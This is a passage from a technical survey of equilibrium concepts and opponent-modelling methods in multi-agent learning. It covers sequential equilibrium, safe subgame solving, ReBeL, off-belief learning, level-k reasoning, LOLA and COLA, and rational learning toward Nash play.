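Bayes' rule fails for an action that the assumed policy never takes, because it divides zero by zero. Suppose the bettor can also bet 0.5, but in equilibrium it only checks or bets 1. The caller still needs a plan for the smaller bet. If it thinks only strong hands would make that bet, it folds, and the bettor could then win the pot with every weak hand by making it. If the caller thinks the hand is strong with probability below 5/6, it calls. A weak hand then loses 0.5 by making the smaller bet, and a strong hand earns 2.5, less than the 8/3 it gets from betting 1. So whether the original policies are still an equilibrium depends on how the caller would interpret the smaller bet. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, ordinary play gives the caller no evidence about which hands would make that bet.

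Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs part of the definition of equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium consists of a joint policy and a belief for every situation in which an agent might have to act, including off-path ones. The belief gives a probability to each way the game could have reached that situation. Two conditions must hold:

- Sequential rationality: in every situation, the agent's policy for the rest of the game is optimal, given its belief and the other agents' policies.
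- Consistency: the beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every agent takes every action with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero.

Suppose a player makes the small bet by mistake with probability δ when holding a strong hand and 2δ when holding a weak one. The caller then believes the hand is strong with probability 1/3, however small δ is. Other error rates would give other beliefs, so consistency alone doesn't determine how to interpret the small bet. But it does require all the agents' beliefs to follow from a single set of error rates. Two agents with the same information must therefore interpret an unexpected action in the same way, and a mistake by someone who hasn't seen the cards can't change anyone's belief about them.

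Every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not sequential equilibria. One example is the earlier equilibrium in which the peasant would eat her corn even under a low tax. That plan does not lower her payoff because the low tax never comes, but it would not be optimal if it did. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that beliefs satisfying the consistency condition can always be explained by a single conjecture about the opponents' strategies, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false.

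### Planning again in the middle of a game

A chess program can ignore how a position arose and search forward from it. Search is also useful in poker, because a policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, has to be coarse. But searching can make a poker program easier to exploit if the program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, uses Bayes' rule to work out which cards the opponent probably holds, and computes an optimal plan for the rest of the hand.

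Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why with a zero-sum coin game. Only agent 1 sees how a fair coin has landed. Agent 1 can sell the coin, for 0.5 if it shows Heads and −0.5 if it shows Tails. Otherwise agent 2 guesses the side, and agent 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Agent 2 can also forfeit, which gives agent 1 a win.

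Agent 2's best plan is to guess Heads a quarter of the time. Agent 1 then earns the same from playing as from selling, whichever side it sees, and averages 0. If the two sale prices were swapped, agent 2 should guess Heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules of the guessing stage would be the same. Agent 2 therefore cannot find its best plan by analyzing the guessing stage alone.

Suppose that under the blueprint, agent 1 plays three quarters of the time when the coin lands Heads and half the time when it lands Tails. Agent 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Agent 1's best response is to sell Heads and play Tails, which earns 0.5 on average. When agent 2 replans, it calculates that a coin in play shows Heads with probability 0.6, so it always guesses Heads. Agent 1 can still sell Heads for 0.5 but now wins 1 whenever it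 plays Tails, which raises its average to 0.75. Agent 2's new plan is a best response to agent 1's blueprint strategy, but agent 1 can exploit it by deviating from that strategy.

Safe subgame solving drops the assumption about what the opponent did earlier. In the version called Resolving, the program adds an imaginary choice before the guessing stage. For each side of the coin, agent 1 can either enter the stage or take the payoff it could have earned there against the blueprint, which is 0 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails. Both sides are equally likely, as in the original toss, regardless of agent 1's strategy in the blueprint. The program solves this enlarged game and uses agent 2's part of the solution.

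Let V(x) be the most agent 1 can earn by entering with side x against the new plan, and V₀(x) the most it could earn against the blueprint. Agent 2 could keep following the blueprint, so a solution never gives agent 1 more in total than the imaginary payments do. If V(x) were above V₀(x) for either side, agent 1 could enter with that side, take the payment for the other and earn more than this total. Every solution therefore satisfies

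V(x) ≤ V₀(x) for every x

and the new plan is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Always guessing Heads fails the test, because it gives agent 1 a return of 1 with Tails instead of 0.5.

Resolving can be too cautious. It rejects the ideal plan of guessing Heads a quarter of the time, because agent 1 would then earn 0.5 instead of 0 by playing when the coin lands Heads. But agent 1 can already get 0.5 in that case by selling. Brown and Sandholm's method raises the imaginary payment to allow for such alternatives. If several later parts of the game rely on the same alternative, they have to share the increase, or together they could give away too much. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

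Resolving can also leave obvious mistakes in place. One valid solution of the enlarged coin game is the blueprint itself, which forfeits a quarter of the time although guessing is always at least as good. Agent 1 can take the imaginary payment every time, so the guessing stage is never reached, and a Nash equilibrium allows foolish plans there. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, apply a weaker form of sequential equilibrium. They require the plan to be optimal even if the opponent enters the subgame with a tiny probability, and take the relative probabilities of the opponent's hidden hands from the blueprint. The blueprint then helps to choose between safe plans without affecting the guarantee. In tests on three small games, the refinement sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. Replanning without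 safeguards also did well when the blueprint was poor, but its results worsened as the blueprint improved.

### Public belief states and ReBeL

Searching a few moves ahead requires an estimate of how good each resulting position is. In the betting game, the value of the position after a bet depends on how often the bettor bluffs. With optimal play from then on, the position is worth 0 to the caller if the bettor never bluffs and 1 if the bettor always does. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a neural network evaluating such a position must receive the agents' beliefs as input.

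A public belief state consists of everything that all the agents have observed, plus a probability distribution over each agent's possible private information. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with a card game in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Suppose two players each get one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces 156 probabilities, one for each action with each possible card. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. Everyone then updates the 104 probabilities that describe the two players' cards.

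If the players' policies are common knowledge, the two games are strategically the same, but the modified one has no private information. A program can therefore search it much as AlphaZero searches chess, with public belief states as positions. Brown and colleagues built their algorithm, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), on this idea. During training, it repeats the following steps:

1. Start from a public belief state and build the part of the game that covers the next few moves.
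2. Choose policies for both agents in this part, and use Bayes' rule to compute the beliefs they would produce at the end of it.
3. Give those beliefs to a value network, which returns an estimated value for each private hand an agent might hold.
4. Improve the policies using these values, then recompute the beliefs and values. Repeat this many times.
5. Train the network to predict the average values found for the starting state, then move to one of the later states and begin again.

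The beliefs and policies have to be computed together because each depends on the other. In equilibrium, a weak hand in the betting game is worth 0 whether the bettor bets or checks. If a search treated these values as fixed, every rate of bluffing would score equally well. When the search recomputes them, bluffing more than a third of the time leads the caller to call every bet, which makes a bluff worth −1.

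In a real match, ReBeL doesn't know its opponent's policy, so it can't know the true public belief state. Brown and colleagues show the danger with a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever either player chooses Scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose Rock and Paper with probability 0.4 each and Scissors with probability 0.2. If a search estimates that the opponent chooses Rock with probability 0.4001, Paper with 0.3999 and Scissors with 0.2, always choosing Paper is a best response, but an opponent that predicts this can choose Scissors and win 2 every time.

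ReBeL avoids this by stopping its search at a random iteration and assuming that players follow the policies from that iteration. A single search may produce a policy of playing only Rock, provided that this happens in 40 per cent of searches. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting play approximates a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the value network is accurate enough.

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty to the announcements. In the modified game, the second player hears the first player's probabilities before choosing its own. If the first player announces the equilibrium mixture, every reply earns the same, so the second player may choose one that would be easy to exploit in the real game. The paper proves that a small penalty removes this problem if the penalty leaves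 only one equilibrium in every later part of the game. A bonus for randomness, like those used to stabilise self-play, meets this condition, and the resulting policies can be as close to a Nash equilibrium as the developer wants.

In 2020, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. It used much less expert knowledge of poker than earlier programs. DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, trained its value network on randomly generated belief states. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on random beliefs in a shortened form of hold'em, it learned nothing useful, but training on beliefs from self-play worked well. In four small versions of liar's dice, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.024 when it searched with counterfactual regret minimisation and at most 0.041 with fictitious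 play.

### Search after ReBeL

ReBeL's networks need an input for every private hand an agent might hold. That is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but not in games with far more hidden information. Later programs have either kept public belief states for games with little hidden information or replaced them with samples.

Student of Games, a program from 2023, kept the public belief states but expanded its search gradually, which let it play chess and Go as well as poker. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) adapted it to Pokémon battles in which both players choose actions for two creatures at once. Each player brings four of their six creatures, so the opponent has only 15 possible selections to consider, and at most six after seeing the first two creatures. The program won 59 per cent of 150 best-of-three matches against people online and briefly entered the top 500. It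 depends heavily on search, since its trained policy alone lost to a shallow search with a simple scoring rule.

In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. The set needed for a public belief state is much larger, because it also includes positions that one player has ruled out but the other thinks that player may still consider possible, and so on. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) estimates that this set can reach 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player Texas hold'em. Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, samples a few hundred of the positions that fit its own observations. It ignores any position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This shortcut isn't always sound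 in theory, but Obscuro scored 85 per cent over 1,000 games against the previous best program and became the first program to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level.

The Stratego program Ataraxos samples hidden pieces from a belief network that Sokota and colleagues trained on the program's own games. It makes one small policy update per search. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead continue training the policy for many updates during a match. They train the belief network along with it, because otherwise the program would optimise against hidden states that its earlier policy produced.

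They compared a learned version of Resolving with unsafe replanning that includes a penalty for moving away from the blueprint. In small games, both made weak blueprints much harder to exploit, though Resolving sometimes made the strongest ones slightly worse because of noise and limited computing time. In large games, both brought larger gains than the single update that Ataraxos uses, and an agent with the extra training won over 80 per cent of Battleship games against one without it. Unsafe replanning often won more than Resolving, but the opponents in those matches were blueprints from separate training runs, which had not trained to exploit either method.

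### Leaving out what a partner's actions imply

In a cooperative game, agents can benefit from inferring a lot from each other's actions. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Agents that train together may learn that a hint about a green card also means "play this card now". This inference is correct for a training partner, but an agent from another training run may use the same hint differently.

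Off-belief learning prevents such conventions by changing what agents assume about past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. They train a policy π₁ as if π₀ had chosen every action so far and π₁ will choose every action from now on. The value of action a after an agent has observed τ is

Q(a | τ) = E[ return from taking a, then following π₁ ]

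where the average is over the hidden states that would be likely if everyone had followed π₀ up to that point. A random player's choice of hint says nothing about its reasons, so π₁ learns only the literal fact that the card is green. It can still plan to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on such facts.

Hu and colleagues test this in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a lamp at no loss, give up 5 to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can also decline to guess, for 0.5. Agents trained by self-play use the lamp as a code and earn 10 with their own partner, but when agents from different runs meet, they lose 10 about half the time. With off-belief learning, Bob would learn nothing from the lamp, so Alice shows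 him the animal and the pair earns 5, whichever runs they come from. A level-k agent that expects a random partner ends the game for 1, because it assumes Bob's future guess will be random too.

These agents are deliberately not mutually consistent. Each interprets its partner's past actions as coming from π₀, while the partner follows π₁. Each starting policy then leads to only one π₁, provided that agents move in turn and choose their actions with a little randomness, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents. Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ restores some inference at each level. If the policy stops changing, the assumed and actual policies are the same, and Hu and colleagues prove that the result is an approximate equilibrium.

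Their Hanabi scores, out of 25, show how much each method depends on a familiar partner. The last column gives scores with an agent trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Partner from same run | Partner from another run | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (an earlier self-play method) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play (blocks conventions that rely on interchangeable options, such as colours) | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
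| Level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used a different network design, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Avoiding conventions lowers the score with a familiar partner by about three points at level 1, but by almost nothing at level 4. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) also uses these levels to study existing players, finding the conventions in human and AI play of Hanabi.

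The same approach would be risky against an opponent. In the betting game, a caller that treats every bet as random assigns probability 1/2 to a strong hand, so it always calls. The bettor can then stop bluffing and earn 1.5 on average, compared with 4/3 in equilibrium. Hu and colleagues leave competitive games to future work, but suggest that training on beliefs averaged over several levels might make the method converge to a Nash equilibrium in those games.

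## Modelling how the other agent reasons and learns

An agent might form better beliefs about another agent by modelling how that agent reasons. But the other agent may be doing the same, so a full model of it would contain a model of the first agent, which would contain a model of the second, and so on without end. In practice, developers cut this regress off at some depth. As a result, each agent usually models the other as taking one fewer reasoning step than it does itself.

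### Levels of reasoning

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) illustrates the regress with the Keynes beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. In the level-k model described earlier, a level-0 player picks at random, so its guess averages 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 25, and a level-2 player, responding to level 1, guesses 12.5. The guesses halve at each level and approach the only equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0. In experiments, most people choose between 13 and 25.

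At every level above 0, players are wrong about others at their own level. If everyone guesses 12.5, for example, the winning number is 6.25. The error shrinks as the level rises, but only because of how this game works. In matching pennies, if level-0 players show Heads, going up the levels produces the same four pairs as the retraining cycle, and level-4 players show Heads again.

Cognitive hierarchy models relax the assumption by having a level-k player expect a mixture of all lower levels, usually with level j in proportion to λʲ/j!, as in a Poisson distribution. With λ = 1.5, a level-2 player in the beauty contest thinks 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, so it expects an average of 35 and guesses 17.5. Players at higher levels have almost the same beliefs, so they gain little from further reasoning, and their guesses settle near 13.3 instead of falling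 to 0. These players still assume that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do.

The best depth depends on the opponents. Cohen and Agmon (2022), in *Optimizing Multi-Agent Coordination via Hierarchical Graph Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning*, prove that level 3 is optimal in their version of the hierarchy, because the step up to it improves the expected return the most. But if the other players all guess 25 and rewards fall with distance from the winning number, a level-2 guess of 12.5 beats a level-3 guess of 6.25. Cohen and Agmon also point out that a level-0 policy that acts uniformly at random may be far from sensible, which biases the levels above it.

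### Predicting the other agent's reaction

Probabilistic recursive reasoning (PR2), which Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds one level of this reasoning into a learner. Before choosing, agent i asks how the others would react to each of its possible actions. Its model of their reaction is

ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) ∝ exp( Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) )

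where Qᵢ is agent i's own estimate of its return. The agent values each action by its return against the predicted reaction. Because the formula contains only agent i's returns, the agent expects the others to favour whatever is good for agent i.

This optimism helps when the agents have the same payoffs. In the earlier shared-payoff game, where matching on A, B or C earns 10, 6 or 4, an agent using the formula expects its partner to match it almost every time, so it values A at 10.0, B at 6.0 and C at 3.9. Agents from separate training runs would all choose A if their payoff estimates are accurate.

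In matching pennies, the same formula makes agent 1 expect a match with probability 0.73 whichever side it shows, while agent 2 expects a mismatch with probability 0.73. These expectations contradict each other, but both sides of the coin still look equally good to each agent, so agents that smooth their choices will mix evenly and reach the equilibrium anyway. This is a coincidence, because mixed equilibria generally depend on the other agent's rewards, which do not appear in the formula. The convergence proof for PR2 covers only symmetric games with only one equilibrium, which must be either the best possible outcome or a saddle point. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper that builds its own versions of PR2, notes that the predicted reactions need not match what the opponents do.

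The experimental results are consistent with this account. In one game with a shared reward, the agents start between a low peak worth 0 and a high peak worth 10, and the slope leads towards the low one. PR2 agents reached the high peak, while agents trained with other methods nearly always ended at the low one. In competitive tasks, PR2 beat most of the alternatives but did badly in a game about deceiving an adversary. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's training method having access to PR2's policies. A model that assumes opponents will be helpful also seems poorly suited to that task.

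Generalised recursive reasoning (GR2) stacks such models into a level-k or cognitive hierarchy. Wen, Yang and Wang tested it in a beauty contest with ten agents, where the target was 0.7 times the average. Independent learners ended at 30.2, PR2 at 9.8, and GR2 at 0.3 with one level and 0.0 with three. They also prove that, with deterministic policies, once one level reaches a Nash equilibrium, all higher levels follow it. Their general existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium only in an enlarged game where the steps of reasoning count as moves.

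### Anticipating the other agent's next update

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presented LOLA, which predicts how the other agent's policy is about to change, whereas PR2 and GR2 predict actions.

Let x and y be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let L¹ and L² be their losses, which are their returns with the sign reversed. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and steps downhill on its own loss. If agent 2 is naive, its next step is

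Δy = −α ∂L²/∂y

where α is the step size that agent 1 assumes, called the look-ahead rate. Agent 1 then minimizes the loss it will have after that step, L¹(x, y + Δy). Since Δy depends on x, the slope has two parts:

∂L¹/∂x + (∂L¹/∂y)(∂Δy/∂x)

with the slopes of L¹ taken at the point (x, y + Δy). The first part responds to where agent 2 is going. The second part, called opponent shaping, takes account of how agent 1 can change where agent 2 goes. An older method, LookAhead, uses only the first part. In the xy game, LookAhead gives the same update as extrapolation, and shaping doubles the inward pull.

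Shaping has its largest effect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which the same two agents play repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent earned −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 0 and the other earned −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81 per cent of the time they learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. An agent that anticipates its opponent's learning can reward cooperation in order to teach the opponent to cooperate.

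In the infinitely repeated game, tit-for-tat by both agents and permanent defection are both Nash equilibria, so LOLA led the agents to a better equilibrium than permanent defection. In matching pennies, LOLA learners reached the equilibrium, an even mixture, in 98.8 per cent of cases, while naive learners reached it in none.

Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order learner, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. The returns are per round of the prisoner's dilemma.

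| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner has good reason to switch to LOLA, but a LOLA learner facing another LOLA learner does worse by switching to second-order LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that there would be no arms race to higher orders. However, only the second-order agent modelled its opponent correctly, so in this game a more accurate model lowered its return.

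A LOLA agent also needs the other agent's loss function and policy parameters to predict its learning step. When LOLA agents had to estimate those parameters from behaviour in a coin-collecting game, about 60 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour rather than the other agent's, compared with 80 per cent when they could read the parameters directly. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* points out that two neural networks can behave identically but have different parameters, and LOLA may then compute different updates for them. Observing an opponent's behaviour is therefore not enough to predict how it will learn, though it is enough to find a best response.

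### When two LOLA agents meet

A LOLA agent assumes a naive opponent, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. The Tandem game, from Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, shows what can follow. Two riders face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle and push with forces x and y. Each would like to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their pushes don't cancel:

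L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x  and  L² = (x + y)² − 2y

For a fixed y, agent 1's loss is lowest when x + y = 1, and for a fixed x, so is agent 2's. Every point on this line is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the agents are at x = y = 0.5, where each has a loss of 0, and the look-ahead rate is 1. Naive learners would stay there. A LOLA agent also predicts that its opponent will stay, but it calculates that the opponent will lower its value by two for every unit the agent adds to its own. Each agent therefore raises its value by 4. Because neither lowers its value as the other expected, both losses rise from 0 to 72.

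With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the LOLA agents settle at x + y = 4/3, where their losses average 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". They judge a learning rule by whether it preserves the game's stable fixed points, where every agent's slope is zero and the symmetric part of the slope matrix does not push the agents outwards in any direction. In the Tandem game, the stable fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

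LookAhead preserves stable fixed points, and Letcher and colleagues prove that it converges to them from nearby if its steps are small enough. But without shaping, its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Their compromise, stable opponent shaping (SOS), reduces the shaping term near fixed points and when the term would work against the LookAhead update. SOS reached the equilibria of the Tandem game and learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. But it does not correct the agents' false assumption about each other, which Letcher had suggested was the cause of LOLA's problems.

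### Higher orders and consistent updates

The obvious correction is to assume a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that assumes a LOLA opponent, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, write this recursion as

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∂/∂x L¹(x, y + h₂ⁿ)

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∂/∂y L²(x + h₁ⁿ, y)

where hᵢⁿ is agent i's update at order n. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. At each order above 0, an agent correctly describes an opponent one order lower, just as a level-k player does.

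In the Tandem game with α = 1, both agents have the same update at every order:

hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y)

For n = 0, the formula hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y) gives the naive step, 2 − 2(x + y). At order n + 1, agent 1 expects agent 2 to move by hⁿ, so it replaces y with y + hⁿ. The predicted sum of the two pushes becomes 2ⁿ⁺² − 2 − (x + y), and agent 1 minimizes the square of this sum, minus 2x. The negative gradient with respect to x is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 2(1 + x + y), which is the formula for order n + 1. At x = y = 0, the updates for orders 0 to 3 are 2, 6, 14 and 30. Agents push harder at higher orders, and the gap between the step each agent expects from the other and the step the other takes doubles with every order.

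If the updates and their slopes do converge as n grows, the limit satisfies two equations:

f₁(x, y) = −α ∂/∂x L¹(x, y + f₂(x, y))

f₂(x, y) = −α ∂/∂y L²(x + f₁(x, y), y)

Willi and colleagues call update functions consistent if they satisfy both equations at every x and y. Each agent then correctly anticipates the other's next step, including how its own parameters affect that step. An earlier paper had claimed that competitive gradient descent, which needs no recursion, computes the higher orders of LOLA. Willi and colleagues prove that it computes the higher orders of LookAhead instead, which involve no shaping.

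Their own method, consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the recursion and searches for functions that solve the equations directly:

1. Represent f₁ and f₂ by two neural networks, which take both agents' policy parameters as input and return an update for one agent.
2. Draw policy parameters at random from a chosen region.
3. Measure how far each network's output is from the right-hand side of its equation. The consistency loss adds up the two distances.
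4. Adjust both networks to reduce the average loss, and repeat until it stops falling.
5. Freeze the networks and use their updates to train the agents' policies.

COLA needs only first and second derivatives, while each higher order of LOLA requires another derivative. Its networks can be small. For the Tandem game, Willi and colleagues used a single layer of eight units, trained for 120,000 steps. They compared the methods on the squared consistency loss, averaged over 1,000 random points.

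| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Third order | Sixth order | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The formula for hⁿ explains the top row. LOLA's update differs from the next order's by 8 for each agent, and 8² + 8² = 128. At sixth order the difference is 256 for each agent, which gives 131,072. The published third-order value is 512, but the formula gives 512 for second order and 2,048 for third. At low look-ahead rates the recursion converges and agrees closely with COLA, but at high rates only COLA finds consistent updates.

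Consistency can make learning more stable. In the xy game with a look-ahead rate of 1, each LOLA step doubles the squared distance from equilibrium, while the consistent linear update cuts it to two ninths. Willi and colleagues prove that this update converges at every look-ahead rate, and faster at higher ones.

COLA also did well in a one-shot ultimatum game, where one agent can offer to split $10 evenly or to keep $8, and the other can reject the uneven offer, leaving both with nothing. At high look-ahead rates, COLA was the only method that reliably reached the even split. The even split is a Nash equilibrium if the second agent would reject the uneven offer with probability at least 3/8. In that equilibrium, the first agent never makes the uneven offer, so the second never has to reject it.

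The results were weaker in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. At a low look-ahead rate, all the methods defected. At a high rate, COLA earned close to the best possible total, but Willi and colleagues say that it did not find tit-for-tat as LOLA does, and elsewhere describe its policy as a noisier strategy resembling tit-for-tat. COLA did not solve the equations in this game either. At a look-ahead rate of 1, its consistency loss was 1.06, far below fourth-order LOLA's 381 but still well above zero. At a rate of 0.03, its loss was 0.16, worse than LOLA's 0.002. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how truly consistent learners would behave in this game.

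### Why consistent updates can miss equilibrium

The consistency equations can have more than one solution. In the Tandem game with α = 1, Willi and colleagues give two, with both agents using the same update in each:

f = 1 − (x + y)/2  and  f = −2(x + y + 1)

The equations don't determine which consistent pair of functions to use, so two agents could each learn a consistent pair and still mispredict each other because their pairs differ. This is the problem of multiple equilibria applied to learning rules. COLA's networks found similar solutions in repeated runs, but no theorem guarantees this.

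The more surprising theorem is that consistent updates need not preserve stable fixed points. On the equilibrium line x + y = 1, the first solution gives an update of 1/2 and the second an update of −4, so both move the agents away. Since agents that anticipate each other perfectly can also be arrogant, Willi and colleagues concluded that inconsistency was not the cause of LOLA's failure, contrary to what Letcher and others had suspected.

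The first solution shows why. It brings x + y to 2 in a single step wherever the agents start, and they stay there. If they start at x = y = 0.5, they end at x = y = 1, where each has a loss of 2 instead of 0. With y fixed at 1, agent 1 could lower its loss to 1 by switching to x = 0. The same is true of agent 2, so NashConv is 2.

Agent 1 keeps its policy because it expects agent 2 to react to a switch. If agent 1 moved to x = 0, agent 2's next update would raise y by 1/2 to 1.5, and agent 1's loss would rise to 2.25. This prediction is correct because agent 2 does learn that way. But Nash equilibrium is defined with the other agent's policy held fixed, so anticipating reactions can keep consistent learners at policies that are not best responses to each other. Once training stops and the policies are frozen, agent 2 no longer reacts, and agent 1 could lower its loss by switching.

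The converse also fails, because naive learners that start on the line x + y = 1 remain at a Nash equilibrium although their updates do not satisfy the consistency equations. Therefore, neither mutual consistency of policies nor consistency of updates implies the other. Willi and colleagues leave open whether consistent updates exist in every game.

### Training against varied co-players

Since 2025, some researchers have stopped building a learning rule for the opponent into their methods. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier work into two groups. Methods such as LOLA calculate the opponent's next update from an assumed rule. Others treat several of the opponent's updates as one long episode and use reinforcement learning to find out how to influence them, but this requires pairing fast, naive learners with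 slow "meta-learners".

In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues explained how such training can produce cooperation. The best policy against a naive learner is extortion, in which an agent rewards the learner just enough to make it cooperate more, while keeping the larger share for itself. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate, and both end up cooperating. For cooperation to emerge this way, the population therefore needs both naive learners, so that agents learn to extort, and learning-aware agents, so that extorters push each other to cooperate.

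Weis and colleagues get both roles from a single agent. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of an episode before choosing each action. Through in-context learning, such a network can adapt to its opponent during an episode without changing its parameters. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In half of their episodes they met another learning agent, and in the other half a fixed policy with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. Their input did not include the opponent's type.

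The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies and trained the agents only against each other. They also defected when told at the start of each episode whom they were facing, because they did not need to infer this from the opponent's behaviour.

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to identify each one and find a good response within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extorters trained together, they became more cooperative, both within and across episodes. An agent thus acts as a naive learner when it adapts within an episode, while the slower updates to its parameters shape the other agent's behaviour.

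This approach avoids the false assumption behind LOLA, because each agent learns from what its opponents do. It also makes equilibrium easier to define. A network that adapts within an episode still follows a single policy that depends on the history, so NashConv applies as usual. By that standard, the frozen agent was a poor opponent to deploy, because a new agent could train to exploit it.

The cooperating agents can't be in an exact equilibrium of the game they trained on either. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, consider the last round in which either agent would cooperate. That agent gains by defecting instead, because the other has no later cooperation to withdraw. In any exact equilibrium, both agents therefore defect in every round. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and consider that long enough for their small networks. If the agents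 punish earlier defections as tit-for-tat does, the gain from a final defection is small compared with the total return, and their policies could still form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. Measuring epsilon would require training new adversaries against the finished agents.

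## Learning to predict opponents during play

A policy in a repeated game can depend on the whole history of play, so an agent that learns during play may be following one fixed policy, as the sequence models in the previous section do. In principle, this removes the moving target problem, because an agent can form beliefs about its opponent's whole policy, including how the opponent learns, and that policy does not change. This leaves open whether agents that start with different beliefs about each other will come to hold consistent ones simply by playing.

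### From a grain of truth to Nash play

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that, under one strong condition, agents who learn to predict their opponents during play eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In their model, a finite number of agents play the same game forever, and later rewards count for less. Each agent knows its own rewards but doesn't need to know the others'. It sees every action and starts with a prior belief about the others' policies. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to it.

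The strong condition, called a grain of truth, is that each agent's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually use. A slightly weaker condition, absolute continuity, is enough. It requires each agent's belief to give positive probability to every set of possible courses of play that has positive probability in reality. Under either condition, the agents' predictions of future play become accurate over time, and play comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

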